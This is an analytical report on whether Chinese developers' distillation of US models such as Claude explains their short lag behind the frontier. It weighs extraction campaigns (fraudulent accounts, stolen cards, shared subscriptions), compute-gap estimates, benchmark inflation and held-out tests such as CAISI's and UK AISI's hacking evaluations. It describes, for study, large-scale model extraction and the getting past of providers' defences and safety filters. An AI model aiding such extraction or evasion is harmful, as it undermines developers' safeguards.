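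Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in a November 2024 paper that they had further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with GPT-4o mini to get 10,750 examples in two languages. They collected the answers, trained the model and wrote the paper within three months of o1-preview's release that September. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

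In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then using those plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

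These papers are better evidence of training use than anything in the leaders' records, because the people who did the training described it themselves. They also suggest that release dates matter less than MiniMax's behaviour implies. GPT-4o was almost a year old when Alibaba's paper appeared and 21 months old when Meituan's did. Delaying the release of OpenAI's newest model by a few months would hardly have affected either project.

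The papers can't show how often the companies' flagship models use such data. Researchers publish smaller experiments more readily than commercial training recipes, and Reuters was looking for documents about distillation, so its collection isn't a representative sample. The government documents it found encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through Chinese industry but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

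A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team keep the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

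CNAS cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm in an interview that unauthorised distillation is widespread. CNAS also argues that competent firms in a very competitive market wouldn't keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. That is a reasonable inference, but distillation could be worthwhile because it is cheap, even if the benefit is small.

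### Indirect evidence from the models themselves

DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood takes this as a sign of how heavily DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. But a model can also pick up the name from web text, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request, because by 2024 the web contained a great deal of text written by ChatGPT, including pages where it identified itself.

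In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek says it trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not add such data deliberately. In the published exchange with the paper's reviewers, its researchers also denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. These statements are about R1 and its base model, not the data DeepSeek is accused of collecting in 2026.

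Writing style is also weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its lists and authoritative tone, but models can also pick up a style from the web or from shared data suppliers. A developer that wanted to hide which model it had learned from could delete that model's name from the training examples and have another model rephrase them, so a model that doesn't resemble its teacher may still have learned from it.

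A sudden change of style between two versions of the same model would be more informative, since the web changes slowly. After R1 was updated in mid-2025, some developers claimed that DeepSeek had trained the new version on Google's Gemini, according to FDD. An analyst could test such a claim by comparing both versions with several possible teachers and with other new models trained on web data from the same date.

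Mahmood also treats the lag as evidence of copying. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American frontier, which Mahmood considers natural for copiers but very unlikely for independent developers. But an independent follower that improved as fast as the leader could also show a steady lag, and the measured lag has varied a good deal.

### How China has replied

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's response to the US advisory on 9 September. A ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said the US was politicizing a normal technical and commercial matter. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute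 countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory too.

Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) dates Anthropic's September report to the 10th. The commerce ministry's statement came a day earlier, so it can't be a reply to Anthropic's detailed claims about fraudulent accounts and forwarded customer requests. The ministry's defence of distillation as a common practice is mainly an argument that Chinese companies are doing nothing wrong, and it is hard to read as a denial that they distil American models.

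Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation for the Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute for the AI industry, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it and called distillation a widely used way of compressing models. Tian's description fits a company shrinking its own model, but Anthropic accused Alibaba of using false accounts to copy Anthropic's.

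Chinese academic criticism focuses more on how the US uses the issue. Fudan University argues that distillation has helped Washington unite companies, Congress and the administration behind one agenda. It points out that the White House memo's measures follow the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had already called for an information-sharing centre for companies, partly to curb distillation. This may well explain why the accusations got so much official attention in 2026, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic's records are accurate.

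The two governments were somewhat closer in private. US officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters article in AsiaOne. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting when distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

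## How much of the short lag does distillation explain?

A follower could train on a lot of text from the leader's models and still gain only a few weeks. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February figures contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is about 8 to 20 times the imitation data for Olmo 3 and dozens of times R1's, and Lambert thought it could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. But Lambert expected DeepSeek's share of only 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had collected them without most of the company knowing.

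Anthropic's September counts are far larger. The table applies Lambert's assumption to them.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
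| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 4 billion | 10 billion |

The total is between 1.9 trillion and 4.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times February's total. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, reports that Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers, which makes totals of this size believable.

The amount of useful training data must be much smaller. An AI agent working on a long task usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new request, so the same text can be counted many times. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it already had, and some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were their customers' questions. Still, if only one token in a hundred was new and good enough to keep, Alibaba would have had 15 billion to 38 billion useful tokens, about as many as in Olmo 3's whole imitation dataset.

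Beyond that point, more text may add little. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts the usual size of an imitation dataset at around a million prompts and says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part. Alibaba had about 150 times that many exchanges with Claude, so a shortage of answers evidently wasn't holding it back, but the count doesn't measure how useful those answers were.

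### What the compute gap implies

Epoch AI starts from Anthropic's more than tenfold lead in compute spending over MiniMax and Zhipu. A way of saving compute helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that inventing new techniques or copying other people's gives followers much of an advantage, because leaders can do both. Distillation favors followers more, because a leader has less to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI considers it the most compelling explanation of how developers with little compute keep up, but doubts that it saves enough compute to close a tenfold gap.

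A rough calculation turns this into months. Suppose that the leader's effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows $G$-fold a year. Suppose also that the follower has $R$ times less compute, that distillation makes its compute go $s$ times as far, and that the two are otherwise equal. Then

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(R/s)}{\ln G}$$

The table uses Epoch's tenfold gap and two illustrative growth rates.

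| Saving from distillation | Lag if effective compute grows 10-fold a year | Lag if it grows 30-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 8.1 months |
| Twofold | 8.4 months | 5.7 months |
| Threefold | 6.3 months | 4.2 months |
| Sixfold | 2.7 months | 1.8 months |

A threefold saving shortens the lag by about four to six months. It removes 48% of the handicap at any growth rate, because the share removed is $\ln s / \ln R$. A sixfold saving, Epoch's upper bound from Olmo 3, would put the follower less than three months behind. Chinese developers have never been that close on Epoch's index, so either the real saving is smaller or they have other handicaps.

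The tenfold gap is the weak point, because it compares total spending and Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers. In Lambert's *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect pointed out that Chinese developers have far fewer users to serve, which leaves them a larger share of their compute for training. If the gap in training and research compute were only fivefold, the formula would give a lag of 5.7 to 8.4 months without distillation, close to the lag Epoch has measured.

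More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says Google DeepMind, Meta and the developer of Grok have regularly fallen behind the best Chinese models despite spending more. Patel, whom Lambert (2026) quotes in *Interconnects*, thinks Moonshot is probably as skilled as the US labs.

### The case for a large effect

Anthropic wrote in February that the followers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In October, it wrote in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that overseas developers had used distillation extensively to keep up with US companies.

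Anthropic bases this partly on its own experiments. In September it reported that distillation had significantly improved models' coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected. According to Wallstreetcn, a student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Both students learned from Claude, so these scores don't measure how well a follower would have done without it.

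The NSA, CISA and FBI make a stronger claim in their joint advisory of September 2026. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Scale and sophistication are good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but they don't show how much the data helped.

Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but most of the 12 models are still too recent to help explain how R1 caught up with o1 so quickly.

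CNAS has an argument that doesn't depend on counting exchanges. US developers buy a lot of expert-written data and many practice tasks from specialist companies, but China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped. Chinese developers must get such data somewhere, and CNAS suggests they get it by distillation. China's data industry may already have grown, however. On a trip to China in April 2026, Lambert was struck by how little outside data the developers seemed to use, but by July was hearing of new Chinese data companies and of developers wanting to buy. Brand warned against relying too much on what the developers had told them in April.

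### Lambert's doubts

Lambert believes that Chinese developers distil, but doesn't think distillation is crucial to their post-training or that its effect would be easy to see in the lag. In July, Lambert estimated that distillation gains a follower "a few months on a specific domain".

Distillation helps a follower mainly when a leader has moved into an area the follower hasn't worked on. Lambert's example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which US models are far ahead. A follower can get started by training on a leader's solutions, but it then has to generate and filter more data of its own and do a lot of reinforcement learning. As developers do more reinforcement learning, imitation accounts for less of the final result.

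According to Lambert, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important because followers can use the leaders' best models to grade their own models' attempts. Lambert replied that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that having Claude Fable grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow and might work no better than a grader the follower had built itself.

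Anthropic's September counts weaken the objection about cost and speed. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly three million requests a day, enough to grade 20 million attempts in a week. Distillers also may not pay full price. Anthropic describes accounts set up with stolen cards, and the agencies describe companies sharing premium subscriptions among many developers. But Anthropic says Alibaba mainly wanted reasoning traces for imitation training, the use Lambert considers most valuable. None of this evidence resolves Lambert's doubt about whether a frontier model makes a better grader.

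Another objection is that distillation can't be enough, because other developers have had the same opportunity and haven't caught up. Open Chinese models show their full reasoning, so any developer can train on it. Brand and Lambert argue that if this were sufficient, everyone would soon match GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. In December Lambert estimated that the best Chinese open models were four to six months behind the closed frontier and that American open models had usually been eight to nine months behind. But some American companies may avoid training on Chinese outputs, and the extra delay of two to five months is about as long as copying a Chinese model would take. Still, the comparison shows that a developer needs more than access to a good teacher.

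Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) also argues that Kimi K3's narrow gap makes it much harder to attribute Chinese progress to distillation alone, and points to China's talent and resources. But few people claim that distillation is the only cause, and we would also expect a narrow gap from a follower that copies quickly.

Lambert's "few months" is similar to the four to six months from the compute calculation, although Lambert's figure is for single domains and the other is for general capability. If either is roughly right, a Chinese developer that is now seven months behind would be about 10 to 13 months behind without distillation. This estimate is loose, and the true effect could be close to zero if the gap in training compute is smaller than Epoch's figure implies.

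### Why outsiders can't measure the effect

CNAS explains that measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders don't have the starting model, the developer's own data or the distilled data, and the records of the distilled data are scattered among several US companies. Each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and by 2027 perhaps more than $1 billion. Even if someone ran the experiment, the answer might soon be out of date, because a leader's model may be much more or much less useful for grading work that runs to ten million tokens than for work of ten thousand.

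Small experiments like DeepSeek's with Qwen students avoid the cost, but they can't show how much distilled data adds to a large model that already has extensive training of its own. The Chinese developers could make a better comparison, and may have done so when choosing their training data. Brand doubts they will publish one, because they would have to reveal how they got past the leaders' defences.

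The strengths and weaknesses of Chinese models don't show how much of the short lag is due to distillation. CNAS notes that these models come closest to US models on coding and science and are further behind on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This may be because coding and science are easier to distil. But they are also worth more commercially, so a developer with limited resources would sensibly work on them first. CNAS concludes that both explanations predict the same pattern.

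scaling01 suggests looking at skills that US developers' safety filters make hard to distil, such as hacking. A follower that relied heavily on distillation should be unusually weak there. GLM-5.2 did do worse on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests than its coding scores would suggest. This is some evidence for distillation, though Zhipu may simply have put less work into hacking. A better test would be a skill that the follower is clearly trying to improve and that the leader's filters block.

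Comparing developers is also difficult. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, observed that DeepSeek had some of China's strongest models despite far fewer reported exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, so heavy distillation didn't seem necessary for building a strong model. But Anthropic later counted 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks of July as in its entire February report. DeepSeek may also have relied more on other companies' models, which Anthropic's records don't cover. Sokhansanj concluded that nobody knew enough about distillation's contribution and proposed that CAISI investigate it.

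### Did Chinese progress speed up when large-scale distillation began?

scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation started by looking for a change in the speed of Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, a popular composite of benchmark results, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less compute. scaling01 called this an interesting observation but not a particularly good estimate, and was puzzled by it. If followers merely repeat the leader's progress a few months later, they should improve at the leader's speed.

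There is a simple answer to the puzzle. If the copying delay $d$ is itself changing, an anchored follower with capability $F(t) = P(t-d)$ improves at the speed

$$F'(t) = P'(t-d)\,(1-d'(t))$$

Suppose a new distillation method cuts the copying delay from nine months to six over half a year. The delay falls by half a month every month, so $d'$ is −0.5 and the follower improves 1.5 times as fast as the leader did. After that half-year, the follower returns to the leader's speed. The start of large-scale distillation would therefore appear as a temporary speedup. But anything else that shortened the lag would have the same effect, and the follower would also speed up if the leader had sped up a few months earlier.

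The spurt may not be general. It doesn't appear on the ECI, where scaling01 estimates that Moonshot improved by 13.8 points a year, Z.ai by 16.2, OpenAI by 14.3 and Anthropic by 18.1 (or 25 with Mythos Preview). Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and developers can train these skills through reinforcement learning whether or not they distil. scaling01 also admits to picking the two fastest-growing Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and to having few models to work with. The index is capped at 100, which might have slowed the Americans' apparent progress, but correcting for this made no difference.

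The dates in the US agencies' advisory only partly fit the idea that distillation caused the acceleration in August 2025. The agencies say Moonshot had been distilling since at least mid-2025, a few months before the acceleration, which is about the right time. But they date Alibaba's and MiniMax's campaigns to late 2025, which is too late, and say DeepSeek had started by late 2024, almost a year too early. The longer record doesn't show a clear change either. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers the period since 2023, much of it before the earliest campaign the agencies describe. When a Chinese model passed o3 in January 2026, several campaigns were well under way, but the measured lag was over nine months.

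The short lag has many other possible causes. Lambert believes that Chinese developers' access to restricted chips, including chips in countries such as Malaysia, increased massively in the six to nine months before July 2026. Brand adds that more Chinese-made chips are coming into use, and that one developer, LongCat, claims to have trained a model entirely on them. Brand also describes teams of two or three hundred young researchers who work on a single model and avoid side projects.

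By July, Lambert was coming to think that Chinese developers get more from each dollar, perhaps because staff and compute cost less in China. An engineer at Moonshot offered a simpler explanation, that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier. In September, Lambert and JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, spent 13 minutes of Lambert's podcast episode *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026) discussing whether distillation explains the gap. In the introduction, Lambert stressed how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

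### Would a delayed release cost the follower much?

A follower can gain several months of progress from distillation and still have a low pass-through. Suppose that losing access to all of the leader's models would put a follower six months further behind, but that using a teacher three months older would set it back only one month. If the leader extends its release delay by three months, the follower's internal lag grows by one month, so its pass-through is one third.

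The teacher's age often seems to matter less than one would expect. According to Lambert, the best open dataset of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried replacing its answers with those of stronger models such as GLM-5.2, but this hasn't reliably produced better students, and nobody knows why. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes many old ones. They say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, which came out in July 2025, when GPT-4o was 14 months old.

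A new release helps followers most with skills that no other model has yet. In February Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was a uniquely good teacher for agent tasks, but expected its advantage to fade within months as other models improved. The same had already happened in maths, where followers now have plenty of teachers. Pass-through for a skill should therefore be high just after a leader makes a breakthrough and fall as rivals, including open models, match it. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study, among other questions, whether existing open models could already give followers the same benefit.

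Kimi K3 is the most important disputed case. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. But Anthropic released Fable only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Lambert thinks Fable probably came too late to have any impact. Both could be right, since Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in five weeks and used it in a late round of training that changed the model only slightly. If Fable did make a large difference, releasing it a month later would have delayed Kimi K3 or made it worse. If Lambert is right, Moonshot could have released much the same model on the same day without Fable.

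## Do distilled models look closer to the frontier on benchmarks than they are?

Chinese models often look closer to the frontier on popular public tests than on new or private ones. Distillation may be part of the reason, but tuning a model to popular tests can produce the same gap, and the evidence doesn't separate the two causes well.

Inflated scores make the measured lag too short. If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, scoring a follower three points too high shortens its measured lag by about two and a half months.

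### Why copying might inflate scores

A follower that distils will mostly ask the leader's model for solutions in coding, maths and science, since customers want those skills and the best-known benchmarks test them. The student may then do well on benchmarks while staying weak at whatever its developer didn't ask about. In an extreme example, DeepSeek's smallest distilled student was strong at competition maths but barely beat guessing on science questions.

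Imitation could also leave a weakness that appears only in long tasks, since it gives the student little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose that a model makes a mistake in a share $\epsilon$ of its steps and then fixes a share $r$ of those mistakes. Its chance of completing a task of $n$ steps with no mistake left unfixed is

$$\left(1-\epsilon(1-r)\right)^n$$

Suppose a teacher and its student both make mistakes in 2% of steps, but the teacher fixes 80% of its mistakes and the student only 20%. If any unfixed mistake fails the task, the teacher would complete 98% of five-step tasks and the student 92%, while on 100-step tasks their success rates would be 67% and 20%. They would score almost the same on a benchmark of short problems.

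Moonshot and DeepSeek both use reinforcement learning heavily, which should reduce this problem, so their flagship models may not have it even if they distil.

### Kimi K3's lag on five measures

Kimi K3's measured lag in July 2026 ranged from nothing to more than seven months, depending on the test.

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 53%, first place | None |
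| AA-Briefcase (long office projects, private) | Second to Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57, third place | 1.5 months |
| ECI, preliminary estimate | 155.5 | 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | Over 7 months |

The first three results come from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company. On its index, Kimi K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. scaling01 interpolated between those dates to get a lag of 1.5 months, and calculated the ECI estimate from Epoch AI's early results and Moonshot's own figures. Fitting trend lines to each country's best models instead gave lags of 2.9 months on the index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

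Moonshot's own launch figures were even more flattering, with Kimi K3 beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of those tests covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, long documents or advanced maths.

scaling01 also used earlier models to work out which ECI score usually goes with a given score on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3's index score implied an ECI of 158.3, which is 2.8 points above the direct estimate and worth over two months of frontier progress. So Kimi K3 did somewhat better on the index than its broader ability would suggest. But the 80% range for the conversion ran from 154.5 to 162.0, so this could easily be noise.

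The private office test is evidence that Kimi K3 did more than look good. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about level with Fable 5 on the quality of its analysis and clearly behind GPT-5.6 Sol on presentation. In contrast, Gudibande and colleagues' early imitation models had a polished style but little substance. Kimi K3 also took an average of 83 turns per task, and a model that couldn't recover from mistakes would probably do badly on tasks that long.

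AI models do most of the grading on this test, and a Claude grader might give higher scores to a model distilled from Claude. Artificial Analysis now uses models from three companies as graders to limit this bias.

Kimi K3's factual recall looks more like the old pattern. It answered 46% of questions correctly on another test, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit it doesn't know, rose from 39% to 51%. Imitating a more knowledgeable model could cause this, but so could reinforcement learning that rewards guessing.

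### Hacking, which is hard to copy

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much wider gap in hacking. The two government institutes used ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn each of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

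The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged between 28 and 29 steps. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best publicly released US models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense because the institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for their tests, and so measured abilities that ordinary customers and distillers couldn't fully reach. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into office work. The assessment was preliminary and didn't estimate the lag in months.

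### DeepSeek V4 on tests its developer didn't choose

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the tests that DeepSeek reported. On CAISI's own tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to these tests in advance, so it didn't choose them for DeepSeek's low scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

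The table gives the percentage scores on seven of CAISI's nine tests. It omits two maths competitions on which DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 scored within two points of each other.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 73 |
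| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 46 | 63 | – |

DeepSeek V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the public science and maths tests but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out tests. One of these is PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. The software results are particularly suggestive, because DeepSeek V4 was five points behind on SWE-bench Verified, which every developer knows, and 16 behind on PortBench, which DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for.

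Still, the held-out tests are also harder. Both models score above 90% on most of the public maths tests, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek V4 was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI assembled from challenges on a university's hacking platform and doesn't list as held out. The gap may therefore depend as much on the difficulty and type of task as on whether the test was kept secret.

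The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI combines the tests. In its overall ratings, Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, and each 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, and DeepSeek V4 took only one test in hacking and one in abstract reasoning, so its weak results on those two tests lowered its rating a good deal.

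OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as DeepSeek V4. If OpenAI distilled it from a larger model, as Epoch AI thinks it did with earlier mini models, this pattern may be typical of distilled models. But the mini model's small size could also cause its weaknesses. That explanation fits DeepSeek V4 less well, since it has 1.6 trillion parameters.

### Artificial Analysis adds private tests

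In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private questions and answers in its index to 40%, to make the index harder for developers to game. According to the newsletter The Code, the next update raised this weight to 45%. A much larger revision on 27 October brought it to 60%.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four days before the October revision, so the model has a score on both versions of the index. The score from before the revision comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the first scores from after it come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of the new index (2026). *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary (祁, 2026), gives the December scores.

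| Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the October revision | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| After the revision | 46 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 12 |
| Early December | 47 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 18 |

Half of the 18-point gap in December therefore came from changing the tests. The gap has since grown by six points, mostly because Anthropic released a better model.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the old index. On the new index, it was 11 points behind Astra. Harder tests can widen a gap just by spreading the scores out, but that wouldn't change the order of the models, so the old index evidently suited Kimi K3.1 Pro better.

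Besides privacy, two changes to the index could have lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score, even if the model had never seen a test question in training. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks on which Kimi K3 had beaten Opus 4.8. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, which isn't private and makes up 15% of the new index.

FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, makes up another 15%. It measures whether the maintainers of a real software project would accept the model's changes. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports scores of 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If private tests were especially hard for Chinese models, we would expect Google's model to be clearly ahead here, as it is on the whole index.

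祁 thinks the revision was reasonable, because complex coding, long independent work and hard science now matter more than answering factual questions. On that view, there was a real gap that the old index didn't show. But the lag in months may still be short. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach an unnamed US model's level on Artificial Analysis' new Progress Index, which tracks capability over time.

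### New questions from the same exam

AIME is a simple check on whether a model's ability carries over to unseen questions, because the organisers write a new exam every year. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024, so the new exam was no harder for them. In one set of test results, seven Chinese models scored an average of 21% lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, while 12 Western models scored 10% lower.

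Individual models vary widely around these averages. MiniMax-M1 fell from 84.7% to 61.0%, but Alibaba's Qwen3 235B fell only from 84% to 82%, about as little as OpenAI's o3. Low scorers also distort comparisons of percentage losses, since GPT-4o lost 60% of its score by dropping from 15 points to six.

It is also unclear whether the overall difference is real. With so few models, chance would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. Two other testers, who used different models, found smaller differences. One found that the Chinese models lost 19% and the Western models 16%, and the other found that both groups lost about 11%.

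Even if Chinese models did generalise worse, distillation probably wasn't the cause in MiniMax's case, because MiniMax-M1 came out in June 2025 and US agencies date MiniMax's distillation campaign to late 2025. The 2024 exam questions had been online for over a year when M1 came out, so MiniMax could have trained on them, deliberately or not.

### Other ways to get a flattering score

A developer can raise a benchmark score quickly by training its model on the tested skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, within a point of Opus 5.5. 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* says that Moonshot started from Kimi K3 and put far more compute into reinforcement learning, covering several hundred kinds of task at once. Moonshot may also have used outputs from US models, but a developer doesn't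 need them to train a model on tasks that a program can check.

This kind of practice isn't cheating if the skill is useful, and US developers do it too. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while designing meaningful tests at the frontier is much harder. A follower is likely to gain more from raising scores, because it can see which tests matter from the leader's launch announcements.

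Test settings also affect the measured lag. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, against a median of 63 million. On the private office test it took nearly an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Kimi K3 might be further behind if every model were given the same amount of time. CAISI capped the tokens DeepSeek V4 could use on its software and hacking tests, which may explain part of the wide gap on those tests.

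Size is a poor explanation for Kimi K3's weaknesses relative to Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 infers from remarks by Cursor's chief executive that Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion. Size could matter more in comparisons with Anthropic's largest models, which are rumoured to be several times bigger.

### How to isolate the effect of distillation

Raschka (2026) says of the Artificial Analysis index that you can't tell from a difference in scores which design choice caused it. To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher would need two models with the same public score, one distilled and one not, and would then test both on tasks written after their training ended. Both would have to start from the same base model, since different base models could generalise differently. If both scored 70% on the public tests, but the undistilled model scored 60% on the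 new tasks and the distilled one 52%, distillation would account for eight points of inflation.

The evaluations by CAISI and Artificial Analysis don't do this. They compare finished products, whose developers seldom disclose what they distilled.

DeepSeek's comparison of two Qwen models, one distilled and one trained only by reinforcement learning, comes closer to answering this question. The distilled model's lead was much bigger on AIME than on GPQA, as expected if distillation helps most with the maths and coding skills that the training examples mainly covered. But it also led on GPQA, so its advantage wasn't limited to those skills. Because the two models' public scores were so far apart, the experiment can't show whether either would do worse on unseen tasks than its public score suggests.

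A researcher could fix that by stopping the distilled model's training when it matches the other model's AIME score, then giving both models the next year's exam. To test recovery from errors, the researcher could give both models half-finished programming tasks that contain a mistake and count how often each one finds and fixes it. Both experiments would be affordable with small models, though the size of the effect could differ in a model like Kimi K3.

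## What happened when leaders held models back and restricted copying?

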